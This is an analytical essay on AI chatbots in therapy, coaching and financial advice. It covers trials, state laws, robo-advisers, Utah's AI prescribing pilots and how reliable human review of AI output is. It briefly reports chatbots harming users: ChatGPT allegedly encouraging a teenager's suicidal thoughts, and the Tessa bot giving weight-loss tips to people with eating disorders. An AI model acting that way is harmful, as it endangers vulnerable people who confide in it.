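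A waiting list protects therapists from losing work. Suppose 100 people in a town want weekly therapy and the local therapists have room for 60. A chatbot then attracts 10 of the therapists' patients and 30 of the 40 people who are waiting. The other 10 people on the waiting list take the vacant places. The therapists still see 60 people and earn the same as before, but their share of the people receiving help falls from 100% to 60%. They would have empty hours only if the chatbot drew away more than 40 of the 100 people.

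Real shortages are more uneven than this. A therapist in a rich city who takes no insurance may have free afternoons while a rural clinic has a long waiting list, and the people on that list cannot afford the therapist's fees.

Coaches have plenty of spare time. The International Coaching Federation's latest figures imply average revenue of about $43,400 per coach. At the average fee of $234 an hour, that is roughly 186 paid hours a year, or fewer than four a week. Many coaches presumably work part-time or have another job. But a coach who loses a client to a chatbot has no waiting list to draw a replacement from.

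The same difference affects what a co-pilot is worth. A therapist who sees 25 patients a week and spends ten minutes on notes for each would save about two hours if AI halved the work. That is time for two more patients, and a therapist will find them during a shortage. A coach with four paid hours a week has little use for an extra hour. Therapists seem interested. In 2025, 56% of psychologists told their association that they had used AI in their work in the past year, up from 29% in 2024.

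### Who confides in a chatbot

Estimates of how many people use chatbots as therapists vary with the method. Padilla's office cites a Harvard Business Review report, based on posts people chose to write online, that ranks therapy and companionship among the most popular uses of ChatGPT. OpenAI and academic economists classified actual messages in 2025 and found that only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. But users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so that share is some 340 million messages weekly.

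The share is larger among young people. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 and found that 13% had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, as had 22% of those aged 18 to 21. Over 90% of the users found the advice helpful, though their own ratings are weak evidence that it helped them.

These figures don't show how many of the users had a therapist, had given one up or had never been able to find one. *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the same bill, attributes the use of chatbots for mental health to both an overburdened care system and the spread of AI. If that is right, much of the use is new demand from people who probably wouldn't have booked a session, such as a teenager who writes to ChatGPT at two in the morning.

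### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers had been testing therapy chatbots for years before ChatGPT. The best known, Woebot, led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. In 2017, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* reported the first randomised trial of such a text-based program. After two weeks, college students who used Woebot were less depressed than students given only information, but no less anxious.

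Later trials showed the same pattern. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term improvements in depression and mixed results for anxiety. Most of these chatbots followed scripts. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Woebot's developers gave 81 people a version with generative AI and 79 people the old version for two weeks. This comparison isolated the effect of generative AI, but two weeks is too short to show whether anyone stayed well.

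The first randomised trial of a fully generative therapy chatbot appeared in 2025. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College built Therabot and trained it on therapy dialogues. They recruited 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, the depressed users' scores fell by 6.1 points, and those of depressed people on the waiting list fell by 2.6. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more among users, and the differences lasted at least another four weeks. Users spent an average of over six hours with Therabot and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist.

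For depression, Therabot's advantage over a waiting list was between 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations. Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 409 trials of CBT for depression in 2023 and found an average advantage of about 0.8 over all kinds of control group. The two figures are similar, but the comparison favors Therabot because a waiting list is the easiest control to beat. Toshi Furukawa and colleagues concluded in 2014 that being on a waiting list may even make people worse, perhaps because they put off other ways of getting better.

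Staff monitored Therabot's messages and stepped in 15 times because a participant seemed to be at risk, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it gave medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users in two months. The trial therefore tested AI with human supervision, which costs more than AI alone. If a clinician paid $60 an hour spent ten minutes a week on each user, supervision would add $43 a month to the cost of the software. The insured patient in the earlier example paid $100 for four sessions with a human therapist, so a supervised chatbot would be cheaper but still in the same price range. For someone without insurance, it would cost about a tenth as much as weekly therapy.

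Comparisons with human therapists are scarcer and less favourable to chatbots. Liana Spytska (2025) studied 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Half used a chatbot called Friend, and half had an hour of therapy three times a week. After eight weeks, anxiety on one scale had fallen by 30% with the chatbot and 45% with therapy. On another scale, it had fallen by 35% and 50%.

The chatbot reduced anxiety by two-thirds as much as the therapists did, at almost no cost, but the study had no untreated group to show how much anxiety would have fallen anyway. If it would have fallen by 15%, the chatbot added 15 points and the therapists 30, which makes the chatbot half as effective. But hardly any ordinary patients get three therapy sessions a week, and a chatbot might come closer to matching one session a week.

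None of these trials shows whether a specialized therapy product is better than the general chatbot people already have. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) designed a pilot to test this, with 185 adults divided between a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and a group that only filled in questionnaires. With about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Two competent chatbots probably differ by less than that, so answering the question requires a much larger trial.

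AI can also support human therapists. Johanna Habicht and colleagues (2025) studied an app that English patients in group therapy could use between sessions. Patients who used it attended more sessions and recovered more often than those who had paper workbooks. The researchers worked for Limbic, the app's maker. They did not assign patients at random, so more motivated patients may have chosen the app.

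### When the conversation goes wrong

The cases of serious harm mostly involve general or companion chatbots that nobody had tested as therapy. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a girl in Colorado who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility.

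Specialised products have failed too. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users tips on losing weight.

Individual cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, because people already in distress are more likely to confide in one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT handled even 1% of those conversations badly, 12,000 people would get a bad response every week. Some of the people in these conversations may also have found help that no one else was offering.

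The cases matter to the market because they affect trust and liability. A patient harmed by a therapist can complain to a licensing board, which can revoke the therapist's licence, but a user harmed by a chatbot has to sue.

### The market for therapists

Before the latest AI agents were released, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that jobs for mental health and addiction counsellors would grow by 17% between 2024 and 2034. Their median pay was about $59,000 in May 2024. Coaches charge more per hour, but their revenue averages $43,400 before costs.

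Online, patients have been choosing therapy covered by insurance over therapy they pay for themselves. BetterHelp sells weekly therapy by subscription, mostly to people who pay for it themselves, and gives the therapist part of the fee. Its revenue fell by 8% in 2024, to about $1.04 billion, and continued to fall in 2025. Talkspace, a smaller rival that had turned to insured patients, grew by 25% in 2024. In 2025, BetterHelp's parent company, Teladoc, bought a business that bills insurers.

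Chatbots may have taken some of BetterHelp's subscribers, but they would have appealed to Talkspace's patients too. The gap between the companies suggests that price matters and that patients moved towards insured human care. This fits the pricing calculation, in which a chatbot has difficulty competing with a therapist when someone else pays most of the fee. The two companies' figures cannot show what happened to therapists in private practice.

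The makers of therapy chatbots had trouble staying in business. Woebot closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. When the FDA's advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any such products. That same month, the founder of another start-up, Yara AI, shut the company down because he had concluded that its product was too dangerous for people in serious distress.

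A general chatbot needs no approval because its maker does not sell it as a treatment. As a result, most of the cheap products used for therapy were not designed for it, and companies that try to prove their product works face the highest costs.

### What the state laws forbid

Several US states have restricted AI therapy since 2025, but three lists from October and November 2026 differ on which ones. All three include Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont. *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine and Utah. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), published by an app company, adds Rhode Island, Utah and Vermont.

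The confusion arises partly because people use "ban" for quite different rules. Moen also lists only laws he could read on an official site. The table follows his reading, except for the purpose and permitted uses of the Illinois law, which come from Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

| State and start date | What the law forbids | What it means for clinicians |
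|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | May use AI for administration and supplementary support; may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations or detect emotions |
| Nevada, July 2025 | Claiming that an AI system is a therapist or doctor; offering one "specifically programmed" to do professional mental health care | May not use AI in direct care |
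| Utah, May 2025 | Selling users' health information; targeting adverts from what users type | Chatbots are legal if they disclose that they are AI |
| Tennessee, July 2026 | Advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | No further rules |
| Rhode Island, June 2026 | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | May not let AI make therapeutic decisions or set treatment plans; need written consent before using it on recorded sessions |

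Vermont passed a law in June 2026 that lets only licensed professionals offer therapy through AI, as laws in Illinois and Rhode Island do. Maximum penalties range from $2,500 per violation in Utah to $15,000 in Nevada.

These laws mostly do not restrict general chatbots. ChatGPT is neither presented as a therapist nor specifically programmed to be one, and the Illinois Act also exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. Someone in Chicago can therefore discuss depression with ChatGPT every night, while a company that offered the same person a clinically tested therapy bot with no licensed professional in charge would risk a fine of up to $10,000. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt clinical research, which suggests that the law might also hinder trials like Therabot's.

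Another group of laws comes closer to covering general chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes twelve state laws on chatbots that maintain a relationship with the user. They typically require the bot to disclose that it is AI, to follow a procedure when a user is in crisis and not to pass itself off as a licensed service. Three of the twelve are in force, and the others take effect in 2027. McQue reports that technology companies are trying to write such rules to exempt some of their main products.

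California came close to a stricter law with Senate Bill 903. An early version followed the Illinois model and would have banned anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) describes the looser final version, which would have banned advertising therapy delivered by a companion chatbot and required the patient's consent before AI could record a session or screen someone for treatment. Clinicians could have let AI make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. That would have allowed an arrangement like the one in the British tutoring trial, in which teachers approved every message before a pupil saw it.

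California's SB 903 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters need a new bill, which would go to a new governor. Newsom did sign a law on minors and companion chatbots that month. It requires independent child safety audits and lets families sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

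### Whom the laws protect

Therapists had a large part in these laws. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) lists therapists' associations and a health workers' union as sponsors of the California bill. Its opponents included the state's hospital association and Teladoc, which would have had to follow the bill's rules on AI at BetterHelp. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, NASW-NV, the state's social workers' association, says it "led the charge" for Nevada's law. The stated aims of the Illinois law include "protecting the jobs" of licensed providers and protecting patients from unqualified products.

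The two aims can conflict. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that Nevada's ban could keep residents from a safe and effective new treatment. The Therabot trial gives that some support, but only for a chatbot under human supervision, and Nevada residents can still use general chatbots. A stronger objection is that where therapists are fully booked, a ban on specialised chatbots protects few jobs, because therapists have no free appointments for the people who would have used them.

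Licensing protects mid-tier therapists in three ways. Insurers generally pay only licensed therapists, which lowers what their patients pay. Licensing laws stop specialised bots from calling themselves therapists. Licensing also keeps out less qualified people who might use AI to do the same work for less money. Autor and Thompson expect AI to put pressure on this last protection in medicine.

Licensing does not stop patients from leaving therapists for chatbots. Patients with mild problems, no insurance and no wish to wait have the most reason to leave, and they are also the patients BetterHelp's subscriptions were meant for. Insurance could also protect therapists less than it does now. An insurer that pays $85 towards each session has a strong incentive to offer a chatbot first and a therapist only if the chatbot fails, and a law like Utah's would allow this.

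### Coaching against a machine

Coaching has none of these protections, and the evidence that software can do part of the job is older than ChatGPT. In 2022, Nicky Terblanche and colleagues compared two ten-month randomised trials of similar design. Students in one trial worked with human coaches, while those in the other used Vici, a chatbot that took them through a scripted process of setting goals and reviewing progress. Both groups made more progress towards their goals than their control groups, and by the end the chatbot's users had gained as much as those with a human coach.

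This is a striking result for a scripted program, but the researchers did not randomly assign students from a single group to a person or a chatbot. The two trials used different samples at different times, so the comparison between them is weaker evidence than either trial on its own. Progress towards goals is also the outcome on which a structured program should do best. A separate trial of Vici found that it helped users reach their goals but did not improve their resilience or wellbeing, or reduce their stress.

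Terblanche and colleagues concluded that AI could replace coaches who follow a simple model, while coaches who rely on empathy would be safer. Many mid-tier coaches follow a simple model, asking what the client wants, what stands in the way and what the client will do by next week.

Empathy may protect human therapists and coaches less than it did in 2022. Amber Barger (2025) gave some people a single session with a human coach and others a session with a simulated AI coach. Both groups rated the working relationship fairly highly, with no significant difference between them. Therabot's users felt a similar bond. But a single session cannot show whether clients would still come back in the third month, after the novelty has gone. In the tutoring trials, many pupils stopped using an AI tutor once they were free to ignore it. In the Kenyan trial of a business mentor on WhatsApp, the advice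 hurt owners who were already struggling, and a coach's clients may also need help choosing what to do.

### Should coaching hollow out first?

Coaching seems more likely than therapy to hollow out early. Clients pay the full price themselves, coaches have no waiting list to fill empty hours, and anyone can sell a competing bot without a licence. An average hour of coaching costs 29 times as much as a month of the cheapest paid ChatGPT plan. A few top coaches, such as Tony Robbins, can sell to a large audience.

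The coaching industry's own figures showed no hollowing out by 2025, when revenue and the number of coaches were still growing. The average fee had fallen slightly since 2022, or by about a tenth after American inflation, but that could mean more coaches had joined from countries where fees are lower. All these figures come from the International Coaching Federation, which surveys coaches and has an interest in the profession's growth. They also predate the AI agents of late 2026.

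The number of coaches is a particularly poor guide to how much paid work they have. State boards can count therapists who stop practising and let their licences lapse, but a coach who goes from four hours a week to two may keep the website, the title and another job, and still count as a coach. AI also makes it easier to start coaching, since it can write the exercises, the marketing and the notes. The profession could therefore grow while each coach has less paid work. Paid hours per coach, grouped by what the coach charged at the start, would be much better evidence, but nobody publishes them.

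Employers pay for a lot of coaching, and like professional buyers of medicines, they may switch sooner than individuals. A personnel department could keep human coaches for senior executives and give everyone else a chatbot. Middle managers who had human coaches would lose them, which is a fairly clear case of hollowing out. But most employees never had a coach, so AI coaching would again gain far more clients than human coaches would lose.

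Licensing may also shift some losses from coaches to therapists. A patient with mild anxiety can legally see a coach instead of a therapist, provided the coach does not call the service therapy, and some American employers' mental health plans already offer coaches for milder problems. A good AI tool could help a coach handle more of these cases, and more safely. Mid-tier therapists would then lose clients to cheaper coaches who use AI, whom the licensing laws were supposed to keep out, while coaches would replace some of the work they lose to chatbots.

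## Who still gets a human to give or check the advice

A patient with mild anxiety may end up with a therapist, a coach who uses AI, or only a chatbot. These services differ in human oversight, meaning that a qualified person is accountable for the advice and either gives it, checks it before the client uses it, or is available when it goes wrong. A market can keep its middle tier and still leave many people without human oversight, for example when a practice loses its price-sensitive clients and raises its fees for the rest.

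### Four arrangements and what they cost

A human may give the advice, as a therapist does. An AI tool may draft the advice, with a professional approving each piece before the client sees it. The tool may deal with clients directly while a professional checks a sample of its work and takes calls. Or the client may use the tool with no professional involved.

| Arrangement | Who usually pays | Who answers for a mistake |
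|---|---|---|
| A human gives the advice | Client, insurer or employer | The adviser and the firm, and a licensing board where the law requires a licence |
| A human approves each piece | Client, insurer, employer or school | The professional who approved it, and the firm |
| A human samples the work or is on call | Client, through a low subscription, or an employer | Mainly the company that runs the tool |
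| No human | Client, or nobody if the tool is free | The company in principle, though its terms usually limit what a user can recover |

A company can be liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Someone who asks a general chatbot the same question has a much weaker claim, because they have not bought a ticket from the company that runs it.

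The cost per client depends on how many clients share one professional. In the next table, a professional costs $150,000 a year, including office and insurance, and has 1,500 hours for clients. Each client receives four pieces of AI advice a week, or about 200 a year.

| Clients per professional | Cost per client per year | Professional's time per client per year | Time per piece if the professional checks everything |
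|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15,000 | 150 hours | 45 minutes |
| 100 | $1,500 | 15 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | $150 | 1.5 hours | 27 seconds |

The software adds about $96 in each case. With ten clients, the professional can give all the advice in person, spending nearly three hours a week on each client. With a hundred, the professional can either talk to each client for about 17 minutes a week or read every draft, but not both. With a thousand, the professional can properly check only one piece in ten, which takes up every working hour. If a company promises a thousand clients that one professional approves everything, that professional has 27 seconds per piece, which may be enough for a tutor's one-line hint but not for a will.

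### The longest record: automated investment advice

Robo-advisers, which choose and rebalance a client's investments by algorithm, appeared in the mid-2000s. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) reports that the five largest in the United States managed $30.4 billion in 2015 and $283 billion in 2020. These services follow fixed rules and are much simpler than a chatbot, but researchers have had years to observe who uses them.

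Reher and Sokolinski studied Wealthfront, which offered no human adviser. In July 2015 it unexpectedly cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. Before the cut, half of American retail investors would have had to put in at least 30% of their wealth to join, according to Rady School of Management's *Robo Advisors*. Afterwards, the share of Wealthfront's clients from the second and third fifths of the American wealth distribution (roughly $1,000 to $42,000) rose by 16 percentage points, slightly more than doubling.

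The old minimum seems to have kept these people out. Most of the less wealthy clients who joined before it fell had invested exactly $5,000, and this bunching disappeared as soon as the minimum was lowered. Reher and Sokolinski found no sign that the newcomers had left a competitor. But the poorest fifth of households did not join even when the minimum was $500, probably because that was still too much of their wealth to put in shares.

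Compared with managing their own money, the newcomers had better-diversified portfolios with an expected return two percentage points higher. In Reher and Sokolinski's model, the benefit averages 0.8% of lifetime consumption. It is 1.7% for people over 55 and 0.6% for people under 35, many of whom would have saved enough to join anyway. The comparison supports the view that automated advice beats none, at least for people already interested in investing, but it does not include clients of human advisers.

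In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) studied what a human adds to an algorithm at a large American service where software chose the investments and a human adviser explained them, answered questions and reassured clients. Clients got whichever adviser had a free slot, so the researchers could compare similar clients who happened to get different advisers.

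Which adviser clients had made no difference to their returns, but it affected whether they stayed. After three years, 90.6% of clients with the better advisers (those whose other clients tended to stay) were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of clients with the weaker ones. The better advisers met clients more often in normal times, while the weaker ones got in touch mostly after losses, when it was too late. Greig and colleagues estimate that a better adviser was worth as much to a client as an extra 0.3% return a year, roughly what the service cost.

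That estimate is based on clients' decisions to stay, so an adviser would appear beneficial just by being persuasive. Every client in the comparison had an adviser, so the study does not show how clients would have done without one. One of the researchers works for Vanguard, an investment company that sells this kind of service. The clients were also well off, with a median of about $479,000 invested, and their average age was 64.

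Investment companies decide who gets a human mostly by wealth. Vanguard gives customers with less than $50,000 an algorithm for about $15 a year per $10,000 invested. From $50,000, they can also talk to a human adviser for about $30 a year per $10,000, and from $500,000 they get a certified financial planner at no higher rate. In its workplace pension plans, Vanguard requires $250,000 for continuing human advice, but people with as little as $500 can buy a single consultation for up to $250. Betterment and Empower both required $100,000 for human advice in 2024, according to NerdWallet's *Vanguard Personal Advisor Review 2024*.

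The thresholds fit the earlier arithmetic. A client with $50,000 pays Vanguard about $150 a year, and fees at that level would cover one professional for every thousand clients. A client with $500,000 pays up to $1,500, which would cover one for every hundred. At the same rate, a saver with $10,000 would pay $30, enough for 18 minutes of a professional's time if there were no other costs.

Companies are now offering AI to the people below these thresholds. In October 2026 the investment app M1 launched an AI adviser for households that wealth managers turn away. It has no human advisers and charges no advisory fee until the end of 2027 (Cohen, 2026, *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*). Vanguard, however, concludes from a survey that people who ask chatbots about money come to value human advisers more, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion (Almazora,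 2026, *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard*).

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has agreed in advance to let human oversight of AI prescribing shrink. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began using AI there to prescribe acne treatments. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay a $4.99 subscription, upload photographs of their face and answer health questions, and the AI picks from a list of approved topical treatments. Patients who do not improve move to a clinician, and licensed staff are available by video at any hour, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

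In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For about the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027 (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

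These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients was affected, and a 5% chance that none of the first 600 was. Sampling later cases might reveal a repeated fault, but if physicians reviewed one case in ten, about nine in ten patients with a bad prescription would go unreviewed.

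Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, reduces oversight only if the AI meets set targets. A physician must check each of the first 250 requests beforehand and agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99% before monthly sampling begins (Utah Department of Commerce). Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its AI's recommendations. That rate would not necessarily meet Legion's targets, though doctors can reasonably differ more about a new treatment than about a refill.

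Utah's first prescribing pilot shows that the stages can take longer than planned. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for $4 each, and physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a sample of about 10%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, a practitioner was still authorising every request. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

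In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending that pilot immediately because the state had not consulted the board. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state replied that the system automatically passes difficult cases to physicians and that patients can ask for a physician. Board members did help develop the acne pilot.

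Nolla's contract is stricter about liability than a typical chatbot's terms of use. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and patients keep their right to sue. It is less clear whether federal law allows the arrangement. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which leaves open whether the product is a medical device that needs FDA approval.

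The price helps explain why review has to shrink. If $4.99 is a monthly charge, each patient pays about $60 a year, so paying one professional $150,000 a year would take the fees of 2,500 patients and leave nothing for the software. Continuing to have a professional approve every prescription would probably require a higher price or a subsidy.

### Who gets a person, and what a person is worth

Many people had no human adviser before AI. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Access also depends on insurance and on where people live. Tara Bishop and colleagues found that 43% of American psychiatrists accepted Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, in 2009 and 2010, compared with 73% of other doctors. The World Health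 Organization reported in 2025 that fewer than 10% of people with mental health conditions in low-income countries receive care, compared with over half in richer ones.

Several experiments suggest that clients value the same reply more if they think a person wrote it. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people the same medical advice under different labels. Participants found it less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label named an AI or a physician working with an AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies to their emotional problems. Those who believed a human had written the reply felt more supported.

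Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard once they learned the replies came from AI.

Auctions with real money have produced results similar to the ratings. McGurk and Khachaturov cite work by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas, who found that people bid less for art they believed AI had helped to make, and that even slight AI involvement lowered bids a lot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market for computer games, by contrast, the label made no detectable difference. People value a game mostly for playing it, but they value a message of sympathy partly because someone took the trouble to write it. Tax advice is probably more like the game in this respect.

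If clients do value advice less whenever AI is involved, AI advice approved by a human is hard to sell. A physician who checks an AI's draft does the work of checking and gets little credit for it. Mid-tier advisers then have a reason to hide their use of AI, and clients who would pay extra for a human cannot easily tell whether they got one. McGurk and Khachaturov propose certifying what the human actually did, such as who made the final judgement and who is liable. They admit that poorer workers may not be able to afford certification.

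### Does a reviewer catch the mistakes?

Human review protects clients only if reviewers notice errors without introducing too many of their own. A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Their results fell furthest short of that benchmark on decisions and tended to exceed it on creating content. Working together helped when the human was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the human usually made the result worse.

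A calculation shows how this can happen. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The table applies these rates to 1,000 pieces of advice and assumes the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones.

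| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 16 | 3 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 9 | 10 |
| Errors after review | 25 | 13 |

Review removes three-quarters of the weaker AI's errors but leaves the stronger AI's advice with more errors than it had. This result depends on the assumed 1%, and the errors a reviewer adds may be less serious than those they remove. Still, review by an ordinary professional is likely to become less useful as AI improves, unless the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, such as what the patient was too embarrassed to type.

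Reviewers also tend to accept the advice they are checking. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group who chose the wrong brand with GPT-4's help made a similar mistake.

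This weakens the tests that Utah uses. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may agree with it because it is there, so 98% agreement could mean either that the AI is right or that the physician is not checking carefully. Having some physicians decide before they see the AI's answer would show which is true. Airports instead project fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens and record how many the staff find.

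Overload makes the problem worse. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. McGurk and Khachaturov list "liability laundering" among the risks of selling human accountability. A doctor who signs off a claim in a second would be a good example, because the doctor can be blamed for the decision without having really checked it.

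Review works better when reviewers focus on the riskiest cases. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with over 100,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest while one read the rest. They found 29% more cancers than the usual two readers per mammogram, with 44% less reading. An advisory firm could do the same by checking every case that involves a lawsuit or a large sum and a sample of the others. The firm would need an AI that can identify risky cases, and risk is probably easier to identify in a mammogram than in a client's account of a family dispute.

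### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, decide on public benefits, help judges interpret the law, or mark students' work in schools and universities. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and must remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

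The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight only has to match the risk, so checking a sample may be enough. (The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people usually have to confirm a match.) These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above.

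The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but in the first two cases people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. European regulators say the human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

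Most advice falls outside both laws because the client makes the decision. A manager who asks a chatbot for a strategy, an adult who uses one as a coach and a parent who buys an AI tutor for use at home generally have no right to a human reviewer. The AI Act still requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. People affected by the advice may have more protection than the person who asked for it. If a manager asks an AI which employees to dismiss and follows its answer without reviewing it, those employees could argue that a machine made the decision.

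Financial regulation makes the seller responsible for the advice, whether or not a human is involved. In the EU, an investment firm has to make sure its advice suits the client, and automating the advice does not reduce that responsibility. M1's AI adviser is registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and American law requires registered advisers to act in their clients' best interest. For a saver with $3,000, that enforceable duty may be worth more than a conversation with a human adviser. Therapy is an exception, since some American states require a licensed human but do not apply that requirement to general chatbots.

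### Unfair, or better than nothing?

Two-tier advice raises concerns about access as well as quality. McGurk and Khachaturov expect that mainly the people who profit from AI will be able to afford verified human attention, while those whose work AI has devalued will not. Wealthier clients are also the most able to complain, so a service faces less pressure when they leave it. Advice without a human may suit the people who need help least, since participants who were already doing well gained most in the Kenyan and Nigerian trials.

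The defence of advice without a human is that many people had little or no access to a human adviser before. Reher and Sokolinski's paper opens with a line from *The Economist* that compares wealth management to an airline on which "Cattle class gets no service at all." On this view, Wealthfront's newcomers had never been offered a human adviser, and a rule requiring one for every client would have sent them back to managing their money alone. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, justified the pilots to KSL by pointing to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers.

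Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI is added to human help or replaces it. A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients and enough therapists for the 200 in most need. Therapy gives each of those patients four units of benefit, and a chatbot gives anyone half a unit. With therapists alone, the total benefit is 800 units. If the clinic also offers the chatbot to the other 800 patients, the total rises to 1,200. If it instead dismisses the therapists and gives everyone the chatbot, the total falls to 500. The clinic could describe both changes as wider access, because in each case every patient gets some help.

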